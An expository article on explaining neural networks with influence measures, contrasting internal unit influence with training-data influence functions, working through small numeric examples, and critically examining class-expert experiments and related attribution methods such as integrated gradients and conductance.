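# Using influence functions to explain what a neural network has learned about a class and why it misclassifies

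## Two meanings of influence in a neural network

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "sheep", "dog" or "car". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose details come from training on labelled photographs. Since nobody writes the rules by hand, they can't be looked up when the network makes a mistake. Researchers have developed several ways of explaining a trained network, and two of them are called influence. One measures how strongly an output depends on an element inside the network, and the other measures how much a prediction depends on an example in the training data. Researchers use both to describe what a network has learned about a whole category and to find out why it made a particular mistake.

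*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) reports a case in which a network labels a photograph of a sheep "dog". We can ask which elements inside the network pushed the answer towards "dog", which training photographs led the network to answer that way, and, if one of those photographs shows several things, which part of it mattered. Studying the first question requires only the finished network and the sheep photograph, while the other two also require the training set.

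### A prediction in small numbers

A classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score, and chooses the class with the highest score as its label. Suppose the sheep photograph gets 3.2 for sheep, 5.1 for dog and −1.7 for car. These numbers come from a Stanford lecture, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), which uses different animals. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 0.13 for sheep, 0.87 for dog and almost 0 for car.

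The loss is a single number that measures how bad the prediction is. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, here −ln 0.13, or 2.04. If sheep had received the 0.87, the loss would have been 0.14. On this photograph, the network does worse than one that scores all three classes equally, which would have a loss of about 1.10. The loss always refers to the correct label, whatever the network answered, and this matters later for the signs.

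A neural network turns an image's pixels into class scores through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in various combinations, and outputs a new list. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network as a teaching example. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers, the first layer turns these into 100 numbers, and the second turns those into 10 class scores. Each of the 100 intermediate numbers is a unit, meaning one element of a layer's output. In networks built for images, a unit can also be a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image.

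The multipliers are called parameters, or weights. The teaching network has 3,072 × 100 of them in its first layer and 100 × 10 in its second, for a total of 308,200, not counting the constants that layers usually add. After training, the parameters stay the same for every photograph, while the values of the units change with each one. I think most of the confusion between the two kinds of influence comes from overlooking this difference.

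Networks also apply a non-linear step between layers, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a deep network, the same unit can therefore have a large effect on a score for one photograph and none for another.

The remaining idea is the gradient, which is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity that affects a result. Each derivative is the rate at which the result changes when that quantity changes slightly. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) works through the function f = (x + y) × z with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The intermediate sum x + y, called q, is 3, so f is −12. Raising z by 0.01 changes f to −11.97, so the derivative with respect to z is 3. Raising q by 0.01 instead changes f to −12.04, so the derivative with respect to q is −4.

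If q stands for a unit and z for a parameter, this sum contains both kinds of derivative that influence measures use. Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters to repeatedly move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards through the layers, and produces derivatives with respect to the units along the way.

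### Two what-if questions

Internal influence measures how a network's output changes when a unit becomes slightly more active and the parameters stay fixed. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the derivative of a chosen output with respect to the unit, averaged over a chosen set of images, such as only the misclassified sheep or every sheep in a dataset. If the derivative of the dog score is 0.8, then raising the unit by 0.1 raises that score by about 0.08.

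Training-data influence describes how a network's parameters, and therefore its predictions, change when its training set changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if a given training example had not been there. The direct test is to delete the example, train again and compare, which statisticians call leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every image in a large training set takes far too much computation. The classical influence function estimates the result without retraining. Koh and Liang wanted to explain where the model itself came from, whereas the earlier work on explanation that they discuss took the model as fixed and asked how it arrived at a prediction.

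A toy network shows that the two meanings of influence can give different answers. The network has one unit with value h and one parameter v, and its score is v × h. Three training images all produce h = 1, and training picks the v with the smallest squared error, which here is the average of the three target scores. Targets of 2, 2 and 2 give v = 2, and so do targets of 0, 1 and 5. The finished networks are identical, so no inspection of them can reveal which targets were used. In both, raising h by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2. Retraining without the third image changes nothing in the first case, but in the second it lowers v to 0.5, so the score of a new image with h = 1 drops from 2 to 0.5.

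A unit's internal influence can also change while the influence of the training images stays the same. If the targets are still 0, 1 and 5 but the unit's value is twice as large for every image, so that h = 2, training settles on v = 1 and all the scores stay the same. Removing the third image still lowers the new image's score from 2 to 0.5, but the unit's internal influence has halved, from 2 to 1. Knowing how each training image affected the predictions would not reveal this change, because it lies entirely in how the network represents the image internally.

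Suppose an engineer finds that one unit accounts for most of the push towards "dog" for the sheep. Setting that unit to zero might correct the answer, but the engineer still wouldn't know which training photographs to remove or relabel. Suppose instead that the engineer finds a training photograph whose removal would correct the answer. The engineer still wouldn't know which units carried its effect, or whether those units also help the network recognise the thousands of dogs it labels correctly.

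Asking which parts of a photograph matter leaves a similar gap in the explanation. In Bacha and George's example of a zebra, a map of the important pixels may highlight the stripes without showing whether the network learned stripes from zebras or from something else, while a list of influential training images doesn't show which parts of those images mattered. Their method, training feature attribution, combines the two by measuring how a training image's influence score changes with each of its pixels.

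In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) put these questions into one scheme, with separate scores for input features, training data and internal components. They argue that the research communities studying them have worked in isolation while using much the same techniques, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They seem right about the techniques, since deleting a training image and switching off a unit are both perturbations, and both kinds of influence use derivatives. But the toy network shows that sharing a technique does not make the results interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the scores by timing, since scores for components describe the network at the moment of prediction, while scores for data go back to training.

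### Where the two measures came from

Training-data influence is the much older idea. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit, the standard method for drawing a line through scattered points. The measure combines how far a point is from the line with how strongly its position lets it affect the line. If two points are equally far from the line, one far out to the side can tilt the whole line, while one near the middle barely moves it.

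In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg described the practical worry behind such diagnostics, which is that a few unusual cases can dominate a fit, so that the model reflects their peculiarities more than the overall pattern. Koh and Liang also point to Jaeckel's 1972 infinitesimal jackknife, a related method that likewise uses very small changes in the weight of a data point.

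These methods were developed on small problems. One dataset in Cook and Weisberg's work had 24 observations and a model with 10 parameters, so an analyst could refit the model without each observation in turn. This is impractical for neural networks, which also violate the theory's assumptions that the loss has a single lowest point and well-behaved second derivatives. Koh and Liang made the calculation feasible for networks and tested whether it still gave useful answers where the assumptions fail.

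Leino and colleagues' idea of internal influence was partly inspired by power indices in cooperative game theory, which measure how much say each member has in a vote. If a committee's three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51, the members with 49 votes and 1 vote have equal power. Either can form a majority with the largest member, but the two can't form one together. Vote counts alone don't show this, and similarly, how active a unit is may not show whether the network's output depends on it.

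Leino and colleagues borrowed a style of argument in which one lists the properties a reasonable measure should have, then proves that only one measure has them. One of their properties adapts the marginality principle, under which an input's importance depends only on its own contribution to the output.

Leino and colleagues also distinguish influence, which is a sensitivity, from attribution, which is the amount contributed. In the toy network with v = 2, the unit contributes 6 to the score when h = 3 and nothing when h = 0, but its influence is 2 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues use "attribution" more broadly, for the whole family of methods, including those that score training data.

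### Helpful and harmful examples

Scores for training data can be positive or negative, and papers differ on whether a positive score means helpful or harmful. A training example is helpful if removing it would raise the loss on the test input, and harmful if removing it would lower that loss. Suppose the loss on the misclassified sheep is 2.04, and retraining without a certain picture of a sheep raises it to 2.10. That picture was helpful, with a score of +0.06. If retraining without a certain picture of a dog lowers the loss to 1.90, that picture was harmful, with a score of −0.14.

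Bacha and George likewise give helpful examples positive scores. Koh and Liang's basic formula gives them negative scores, because it measures how the test loss changes when a training example gets more weight, and more weight on a helpful example lowers the loss. Koh and Liang therefore negate the score when they rank images from most to least helpful.

Because the loss is measured against the correct label, the training images that pushed the sheep towards "dog" are harmful and appear at the negative end of the list. If a program measured the loss against the network's own answer, "dog", the images that supported the mistake would appear at the positive end, and with only two classes every sign would flip. The sign of an internal influence, by contrast, gives the direction in which the chosen output moves when the unit's activation rises. A unit with positive influence on the dog score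 therefore pushes the network towards the wrong answer for this sheep but towards the correct one for a real dog.

A training example can be harmful even when nothing is wrong with it. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images for a test image of a 7 were correctly labelled 7s. By the model's calculation, these images were so unlike the test image that including them in the training data made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

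## Internal influence averaged over a class

To measure the influence of units inside a network, a researcher first cuts the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, h, turns an image x into a list of unit values, z = h(x). The part after the cut, g, turns those values into the number to explain, such as the sheep score, so the whole calculation is f(x) = g(h(x)). Leino and colleagues call the cut a slice and the number a quantity of interest. They also choose a distribution of interest, P, which gives each image a weight. The influence of unit j is the average over P of the derivative of g with respect to that unit:

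influence of unit j = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

For a class of N equally weighted photographs, the integral is the average of N derivatives, one for each photograph. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when unit j changes slightly and the other units in the layer stay at their values for that photograph.

Suppose a layer has two units and the sheep score is g = 3z₁ + z₁z₂. The derivative is 3 + z₂ with respect to z₁ and z₁ with respect to z₂. Three sheep photographs produce the unit values (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5). Unit 1 then has derivatives of 3, 4 and 8, so its influence on the class is their average, 5. Unit 2 has derivatives of 1, 2 and 0, so its influence is 1. The third photograph adds the most to the influence of unit 1, even though unit 1 is inactive there.

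### Slice, quantity and distribution

At the earliest cut, the units are the pixels, and influence is the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Averaging this over a class makes little sense, since the same pixel can show wool in one photograph and sky in the next. Leino and colleagues prefer later cuts because units there can represent more general concepts. The choice of cut also affects a unit's influence. In the small example, a later cut could treat the product w = z₁z₂ as a unit, which makes the score 3z₁ + w. The influence of z₁ is then 3 instead of 5, because the rest of its effect passes through w.

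The choice of quantity can matter even more. Suppose a unit that responds to fur raises the sheep score at a rate of 0.9 and the dog score at a rate of 0.8. Its influence on the difference between the two scores is only 0.1, so it hardly helps the network tell a sheep from a dog. Leino and colleagues measured influence on such a difference in VGG16, an image classifier, to find out what separates "sports car" from "convertible". In most of the photographs, the region feeding the most influential feature map contained the top of the car, where the two kinds of car differ.

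If the distribution contains only one image, influence is the gradient at that image and explains nothing beyond it. Averaging over all sheep images identifies the units that usually matter for that class, while averaging over the whole dataset identifies those that matter generally. A researcher must also decide whether to group images by their true label or by the network's answer. The sheep that the network labels "dog" belongs to the sheep average in the first case and to the dog average in the second.

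A less obvious distribution leads to integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for scoring pixels. It starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, and fades it gradually into the real image x. The score of pixel i is the average derivative along the way, multiplied by the total change in the pixel:

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

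The integral is an influence whose distribution of interest is the line of faded images. Integrated gradients multiplies this integral by the difference between the input and the baseline, and influence does not. For F = 3x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the influence is 3 and the integrated gradient is 6. Much of the later dispute is about whether the measure should include this factor.

### Why an average of derivatives

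Other summaries of a class are possible, such as the median derivative or the average activation. Leino and colleagues justify their choice with a uniqueness proof, which begins with the influence of a network's inputs and rests on three axioms.

Under linear agreement, the influence of an input in a linear model, f = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, is its coefficient. Under distributional marginality, if two models have the same derivative with respect to an input at every point the distribution can produce, the input must have the same influence in both, however much the models differ elsewhere. Under distribution linearity, the influence over a mixture of groups is the average of the groups' influences, weighted by each group's share of the mixture. If 70% of the sheep are adults and 30% are lambs, the influence for sheep is 0.7 times the influence for adults plus 0.3 times the influence for lambs.

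The proof starts with a single image a. Let c be the derivative of f with respect to input i at a. The linear model c × xᵢ has the same derivative there, so by distributional marginality input i has the same influence in both models. By linear agreement, that influence is c, so the influence of an input on a single image must be its derivative there. Any distribution is a mixture of single images, so by distribution linearity the input's influence over a distribution must be the average of its derivatives at those images.

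Two more axioms extend the result to units inside the network. Slice invariance requires a unit's influence to stay the same if a change of slice preserves both how the network computes the unit and how the output depends on it. In the small example, unit 1 has the same influence whether the rest of the layer holds z₂ or the pixels that determine z₂. Replacing z₂ with the product w changes how the output depends on z₁ when everything else is fixed, so the axiom allows the drop from 5 to 3. The preprocessing axiom covers an input whose value always follows from the other inputs. If that input is replaced by a unit that computes the same value, the unit must have the influence that the input had.

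To apply these axioms to unit j, we can replace the slice with one that contains all the pixels plus zⱼ, which slice invariance permits. zⱼ then acts as one more input to the later part of the network, and by the preprocessing axiom the unit has the same influence as such an input would have. By the result for inputs, that influence is the average derivative in the definition.

The theorem assumes linear agreement, which is more debatable than it looks because units, unlike pixels, need not share a common scale. In the toy network, doubling the unit's value and halving its weight halved its influence but changed no prediction. Such rescaling can also change a ranking. If unit A has a weight of 2 and unit B has a weight of 3, rescaling B in this way lowers its weight to 1.5, so A ranks above B although the network behaves exactly as before.

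Distributional marginality is meant to keep explanations from depending on images the network will never receive, which is a good aim. But it also makes the network's behavior on inputs outside the class irrelevant, including what it would do without a given unit. Distribution linearity rules out taking the median of the derivatives, which an unusual image can't shift far. It allows averaging their absolute values, which also satisfies distributional marginality and fails only linear agreement, because a coefficient of −2 would get an influence of 2.

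Slice invariance seems hard to object to. Preprocessing is more open to objection, because it assigns an influence even to a value that never varies independently of the others. Suppose two units, z₁ and z₂, are equal for every possible photograph, and the output is z₁ − z₂. The output is always 0, yet the units have influences of +1 and −1. These influences correctly describe the effect of directly changing one unit, but not how the network's output varies from one photograph to another.

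### Where the average misleads

If a unit amplifies the signal from the rest of its layer, its influences can cancel out when averaged over a class with varied members. An example is the output g = z₁(z₂ − z₃) and a class with two members, whose unit values are (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The derivative with respect to z₁ is z₂ − z₃, which is +2 for the first member and −2 for the second, so the class average is 0. But unit 1 matters to both members, because setting it to zero changes their outputs from 2 and −2 to 0. Units 2 and 3 have average influences of +1 and −1, so ranking the units by the size of their average influence puts unit 1 last.

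Averaging absolute values would give unit 1 an influence of 2 and rank it first. Attribution patching, a method for finding the important connections in a language model, multiplies a derivative by the change in an activation to estimate the effect of swapping in the activation from another prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also takes the absolute value of this estimate before averaging over pairs of prompts. This discards the sign, so the average no longer shows whether a unit raises or lowers the score of a class. Reporting the average of the signed derivatives together with their spread would show both the direction and the size of a unit's influence.

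Saturation causes a different failure. For g = 1 − max(0, 1 − z), the output rises with z until z reaches 1 and then stays flat. At z = 2, the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, yet setting z to 0 reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue against plain gradients. Averaging over a class does not help if every member lies on the flat part, which may well happen when a unit detects a feature that all sheep clearly show. The axioms also rule out any other answer. A constant function equal to 1 has the same zero derivative at all these points, so distributional marginality requires g to have the same influence as the constant function.

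Integrated gradients avoids the problem by taking derivatives at inputs outside the class. Between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, the full output. For language models, *SAGE* (2024) describes integrated gradients as a way around the zero gradients that cause problems for attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) links many of the important components that attribution patching missed to saturation in attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the other words in a text.

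Using a probability as the quantity of interest can also give borderline images too much weight in the average. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A borderline image can therefore count about 25 times as much as one classified correctly with high confidence. Suppose 90 sheep photographs have p = 0.99, another 10 have p = 0.5, and a unit affects only the sheep score, equally in all of them. The 10 borderline photographs then supply about 74% of the unit's influence, so the average mostly describes them rather than the typical sheep photograph. Confident errors also count for little, because the factor is the same at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99.

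Leino and colleagues use softmax outputs, so this weighting affects their class averages. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, use the scores before the softmax and subtract the mean over all classes. The misclassified sheep's scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 have a mean of 2.2, so the adjusted scores are 1.0, 2.9 and −3.9. A unit that raises all three scores equally then has no influence, as it should, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Equal changes also cancel in the difference between two class scores, which is often better for explaining why the network chose "dog" over "sheep".

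### Influence or attribution

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object to the measure itself. They want the scores of a layer's units to add up to the change in output between a baseline and the actual input, a property called completeness. Their alternative, conductance, tracks the units as a black image fades into the photograph. At each small step, one multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to a unit by the change in that unit, then adds up the products:

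conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂zⱼ) × (dzⱼ/dt) dt

Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues derived this simpler form, which shows that conductance is a version of integrated gradients for a hidden layer. Conductance multiplies each derivative by the change in the unit's value, so doubling that value and halving the unit's weight leaves conductance the same, which removes the scaling problem. Completeness also gives conductances a clear meaning that influences lack, because influences don't add up to anything in particular. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

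The disagreement is clearest in a tiny network that Dhamdhere and colleagues offer as a counterexample. A unit takes the value −x, and the output equals the unit. For x = 1, the output is −1 but the unit's internal influence is +1, and they consider this mismatch of sign a serious defect. Conductance gives −1. Both numbers are correct, because internal influence measures how sensitive the output is to the unit, while conductance measures what the unit contributed to the output. Raising the unit from −1 to −0.9 raises the output by the same amount, so the sensitivity is +1.

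That distinction explains the example, but the uniqueness theorem can't establish which measure is better. The theorem assumes linear agreement, which requires a unit's score in a linear model to be its coefficient. Dhamdhere and colleagues think the obvious score is the coefficient times the change in the unit, so they reject that premise and need not accept the theorem's conclusion.

Their experiments favour conductance for at least some purposes. On 100 photographs, they switched off feature maps one at a time and compared the drop in the score with each measure. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence. On a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, it was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for internal influence. They attribute the negative correlation to the factors that internal influence leaves out, one of which is mostly negative in that network. The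 product of gradient and activation had even higher correlations, 0.92 and 0.99, but they discount this because removing units one by one is so similar to calculating that product. These comparisons average influence along the line from a baseline to one input, so they don't test the class average.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. They took four sets of five image classes, combined each measure over about 30 training images per class, and kept the highest-scoring feature maps. They then trained a simple classifier on those maps alone. With 20 maps, average accuracy was 87.8% for conductance, 84.4% for gradient times activation, 72.5% for internal influence and 60.5% for activation alone. Sensitivity evidently carries information that activity lacks, but using both worked better for picking out the units that identify a class.

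Most of the gain may come from simply multiplying the gradient by the unit's difference from its baseline value. Shrikumar and colleagues compared this product with conductance on a network for handwritten digits. The two predicted the effect of removing units with almost the same average error, 457.3 and 457.9 in the first layer they studied. They warn against expecting this elsewhere, because the product still fails under saturation.

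*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) disproved the original form of Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy completeness and a few other axioms. The claim's proof came from the economics of cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand grows, but a network's output can fall as an input grows. The paper repaired the result by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the output never decreases on the way from the baseline. The repaired theorem covers only paths on which every value moves in one direction. A hidden unit's value can rise and then fall while a black image fades into a photograph, so the theorem does not always cover conductance.

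Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying completeness and a form of linearity can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds to changes near a particular input. For example, raising z above 2 does not change the saturated unit's output. The gradient at z = 2 is 0, which correctly reflects this, but the integrated gradient is 1, which could wrongly suggest that the output would rise. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple gradients more reliable for questions about very small changes, and they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs for larger ones.

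So the choice of measure depends on the change being considered. Influence suits a small adjustment to a unit, while switching the unit off calls for a measure of contribution or for the experiment itself. Leino and colleagues use influence for both. To build their class experts, they rank units by influence and then set all but a few of them to zero, which is a large change. The distinction between influence and attribution supports their definition of influence more than it supports using influence to choose which units to keep.

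### From image classifiers to language models

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a sentence with a missing verb, their quantity of interest was the score of the correct form, such as "is", minus the score of the wrong one, "are". Their distribution of interest covered the inputs along a line between an uninformative input and the actual words. They wanted to find the route by which a word affects the answer, which the influence of single units can't show.

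A pattern here is a sequence of points in the network, such as one word's representation in each successive layer. Its influence is the product of the derivatives from each point to the next, averaged over the distribution. Averaging the derivatives before multiplying them can give a different result. For example, if two inputs give derivatives of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) along a two-step pattern, both products are 1, so the pattern's influence is 1. Averaging each step first would give 0 and 0, and the pattern would appear to have no influence.

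BERT has too many routes to check them all, so Lu and colleagues start with only the input word and the output, then add one point per layer, each time choosing the one that keeps the pattern's influence highest. This search may miss the best route, and it can't represent information that spreads over several points in a layer. In the most detailed patterns it found, 75.4% of the points were skip connections, which copy a word's representation unchanged past a layer's attention, so tracing information through attention alone would miss them.

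Some of the patterns suggest that BERT can be right for the wrong reason. In sentences of the form "the farmer that the parents love is tall", the verbs "love" and "hate" pushed the model towards the singular "is", much as a singular noun would, and the singular happened to be correct. "Like" pushed it less, and accuracy was 82% with "like", compared with 99% with "hate" and 100% with "love". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such interpretations need more quantitative support.

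Lu and colleagues' work also bears on the dispute over conductance. They kept only the word representations that each method selected and set all others to zero. Across seven language tasks, accuracy was at least 96% with influence patterns and between 71% and 95% with conductance. With ordinary internal influence it was between 49% and 71%, often no better than guessing. Anupam Datta is an author of both this work and the original proposal of internal influence, so the unfavourable result doesn't come from a rival research group.

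Following routes also helps when effects cancel within a single input. A unit can raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer, leaving a total derivative near zero. *AtP* blocks the gradient at a later layer so that the opposing effects no longer cancel.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly borrowed parts of the method. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for a path with one neuron per layer in image classifiers that use the transformer architecture, as language models do. They consider scoring paths by pattern influence but prefer their own score. As they define it, this score multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of every neuron on the path, taken as all those neurons grow together from zero. It therefore lacks completeness. If the output is the sum of two neurons with values of 1 and 3, the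 score is 8 although the output is 4. Still, they found that images of the same class tend to share neurons on their paths, and that classes with similar meanings have similar paths. Comparing which neurons recur avoids the cancellation that affects signed averages.

*Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies a related technique, Grad-CAM, to brain scans. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over all positions in a feature map and uses the result to weight that map. The researchers then averaged the weighted maps of people with autism and subtracted the average for a control group. A separate classifier makes the final prediction, so the maps explain the scores of the feature-extraction network, not the diagnosis.

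Two works study networks that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a number that describes how plentiful the rational solutions of the curve's equation are. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, average the derivative of a class score over the curves that the network assigns to that class. They tracked this average during training and saw the network come to rely on the inputs for small primes. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) instead ranks neurons by their weight on the difference between two class scores. This difference is linear in the neurons' activations, so each neuron's influence is the same for every input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 20 neurons with the largest weights separated the two ranks with a score of 0.956. A classifier that the researchers fitted to the activations of 20 neurons reached 0.992. For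 several neurons, the sign of the weight pointed to one rank while the neuron fired more strongly for the other.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) replaces the derivative with a larger step. The researchers shift the activity at one place in a Gemma or Qwen language model up and down by two standard units, measure the difference between the two results at a later place, and divide it by four. For the saturated unit at z = 2, the shifts would give outputs of 1 and 0 and so an influence of 0.25, whereas the derivative gives 0. The larger step also moves the network further from the states that real prompts produce, which distributional marginality was meant to prevent.

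## What a network has learned about a class

Leino and colleagues argue that a small set of units in one layer holds the "essence" of what a network has learned about a class. They reason that few units have a high influence on the class, that the same units matter for nearly all its members, and that these units are enough on their own to recognise it. If they are right, we can find out what a network has learned about chainsaws by studying a few dozen units instead of several thousand. Their evidence comes from two versions of the paper, released in February and November 2018. The versions use different networks for one experiment and give different results for another.

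### Removing units in order of influence

Leino and colleagues tested whether the same units matter across a class by switching units off one after another, from most to least influential, and recording how fast the class score fell. They ranked the units in two ways. One ranking used only the derivatives at a single image, so it differed from image to image. The other used the class average and was the same for all images. If each image depended on different units, the score would fall much more slowly under the shared ranking.

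In February, Leino and colleagues ran this test on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, using images of the digit 3 from the MNIST dataset. In November they ran it on VGG16, using five randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both times the two curves nearly coincided, so the class average picked out units about as well as a separate calculation for each image. The two rankings showed a clear gap for the pixels of the ImageNet photographs, as expected when the same object appears in different places.

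This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tests used a fully connected layer late in the network. If the class score were a weighted sum of that layer's units, each unit's derivative would be its weight, which is the same for every image, and the two rankings would be identical whatever the images contained. Suppose the sheep score is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and half of the sheep photographs activate only unit 1 while the other half activate only unit 2. Neither unit is active for every sheep, yet both have an influence of 2 on the score for every photograph. VGG16 has non-linear steps between this layer and the output, so its derivatives can vary and the small gap is still some evidence, though an earlier layer would have been a harder test.

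A steep fall in the curves would suggest that only a few units matter. On LeNet, the score reached its floor about four times sooner when Leino and colleagues removed units than when they removed pixels ranked by integrated gradients. But the pixel curve fell faster at first, and the area under the unit curve was only about 8% smaller. One percent of the units is also hard to compare with one percent of the pixels, because a unit in this layer can draw on the whole image. Removing units in random order would have been a better comparison, but neither version reports that test.

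### Class experts

The most ambitious claim is that the influential units are enough to recognise the class. To test this, Leino and colleagues built class experts from a VGG16 layer with 4,096 units. They kept the α units with the greatest positive average influence on the class and the β units with the most negative influence, set the others to zero, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Zeroing units can give the later layers inputs unlike any that real photographs produce. It also discards units whose effects cancel out in the class average.

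An expert answers yes if the reduced network still chooses the class, and no if it chooses any other. Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of α and β and kept the one with the best recall, provided precision did not suffer. Recall is the share of the class's images that get a yes, and precision is the share of yes answers that are correct. They reported these recall figures for five randomly chosen classes:

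| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation (February) | Expert chosen by activation (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | 0 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | 0 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | 0 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | 0 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | 0 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case. The original network missed 86% of the chainsaws, while an expert with fewer units missed only 29%, apparently with no false alarms.

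The last two columns show experts built from the units with the highest average activation, and their results differ between the two versions. In the February version, the experts for all five classes had zero recall, which Leino and colleagues took as a sign that activation is a poor indicator of a unit's relevance. In the November version, recall for the same classes ranged from .21 to .79. That version also reports that activation experts with only about 1% of the units had zero recall in every case, and that matching the original network took at least half of the units. The February figures may therefore come from small experts and the November figures from the best experts of any size.

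The correction changes what the table shows. Influence is still the better way to choose units, especially when keeping only a few. But in the November figures, the activation experts also had higher recall than the original network on all five classes. So raising recall doesn't require choosing units by influence, and some of the gain may come simply from switching units off.

### Knowledge of the class or a shifted balance

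Leino and colleagues also published a grid of F1 scores for one randomly chosen class at different values of α and β. An F1 score combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of correct yes answers, divided by the number of images in the class plus the number of yes answers. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of .14, like the original network on chainsaws, has an F1 score of only .25.

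The two versions label the axes of their grids in opposite order. According to the February caption, the rows give the number of positive units and the columns the number of negative ones, while the November caption has them the other way round. Only the November order makes sense of the numbers. Under the February caption, 40 units that all push the network away from the class would recognise it well by themselves, and adding hundreds of units that push towards it would ruin the result. With the axes swapped, the February grid gives the following:

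| Positive units | F1 with no negative units | Best F1 | Negative units in the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .78 | .78 | 0 |
| 40 | .82 | .86 | 40 |
| 80 | .39 | .87 | 160 |
| 120 | .08 | .89 | 240 |
| 160 | .06 | .92 | 320 |
| 240 | .00 | .88 | 640 |

The first two rows support the idea of an essence, since 20 to 40 units, at most 1% of the layer, already do well. The other rows fit it less well. If the most influential units held what the network had learned about the class, adding units that favour the class should do little harm, but 240 positive units alone score zero. Good results return only with enough negative units, and from 80 positive units upwards the best experts have at least twice as many negative units as positive ones. Performance seems to depend on the balance between evidence for and against the class.

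The November grid, which covers larger experts, shows how the detector fails. Leino and colleagues print the scores to enough decimals to work out the underlying counts, which fit a test set of 71 images of the class and 77 others. The whole layer identifies 37 of the 71 with no false alarms. With 32 positive units and no negative ones, the detector identifies 64 but also accepts 18 of the other images. With 128 positive units it identifies all 71 but accepts 73 of the 77 others, and with 256 it accepts every image. The best expert has 512 positive and 512 negative units, and it identifies 67 with 4 false alarms.

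A classifier that labels every example positive gets an F1 score of .65 on a test set like this one, but would score near zero if the class made up a tiny part of the test set. That would explain why a similar number of positive units resulted in a score of .65 in November and zero in February.

Lowering the threshold for assigning a photograph to the class can produce the same pattern without isolating any knowledge of the class. Suppose the chainsaw score minus the highest other score is −3, −1 and +1 for three photographs of chainsaws, and −8 and −6 for two photographs of other things. The network recognises only the third chainsaw. Switching off units that lower the chainsaw score by 4 in every photograph changes the differences to +1, +3 and +5 for the chainsaws and −4 and −2 for the others, so recall rises from a third to 1 and precision stays at 1. Adding 4 to the original network's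 chainsaw score would have exactly the same effect.

An expert would show more than this if it changed the ranking of the photographs, for example by moving a chainsaw above other images that had outscored it. One could test this by lowering the original network's threshold until its recall matches the expert's, then comparing their precision. One could also build experts from random units, with the same numbers of positive and negative ones. Neither version reports either control. The random-unit control matters for the small experts too, because a random set of 32 units might carry enough information to tell 71 images of one class from 77 others.

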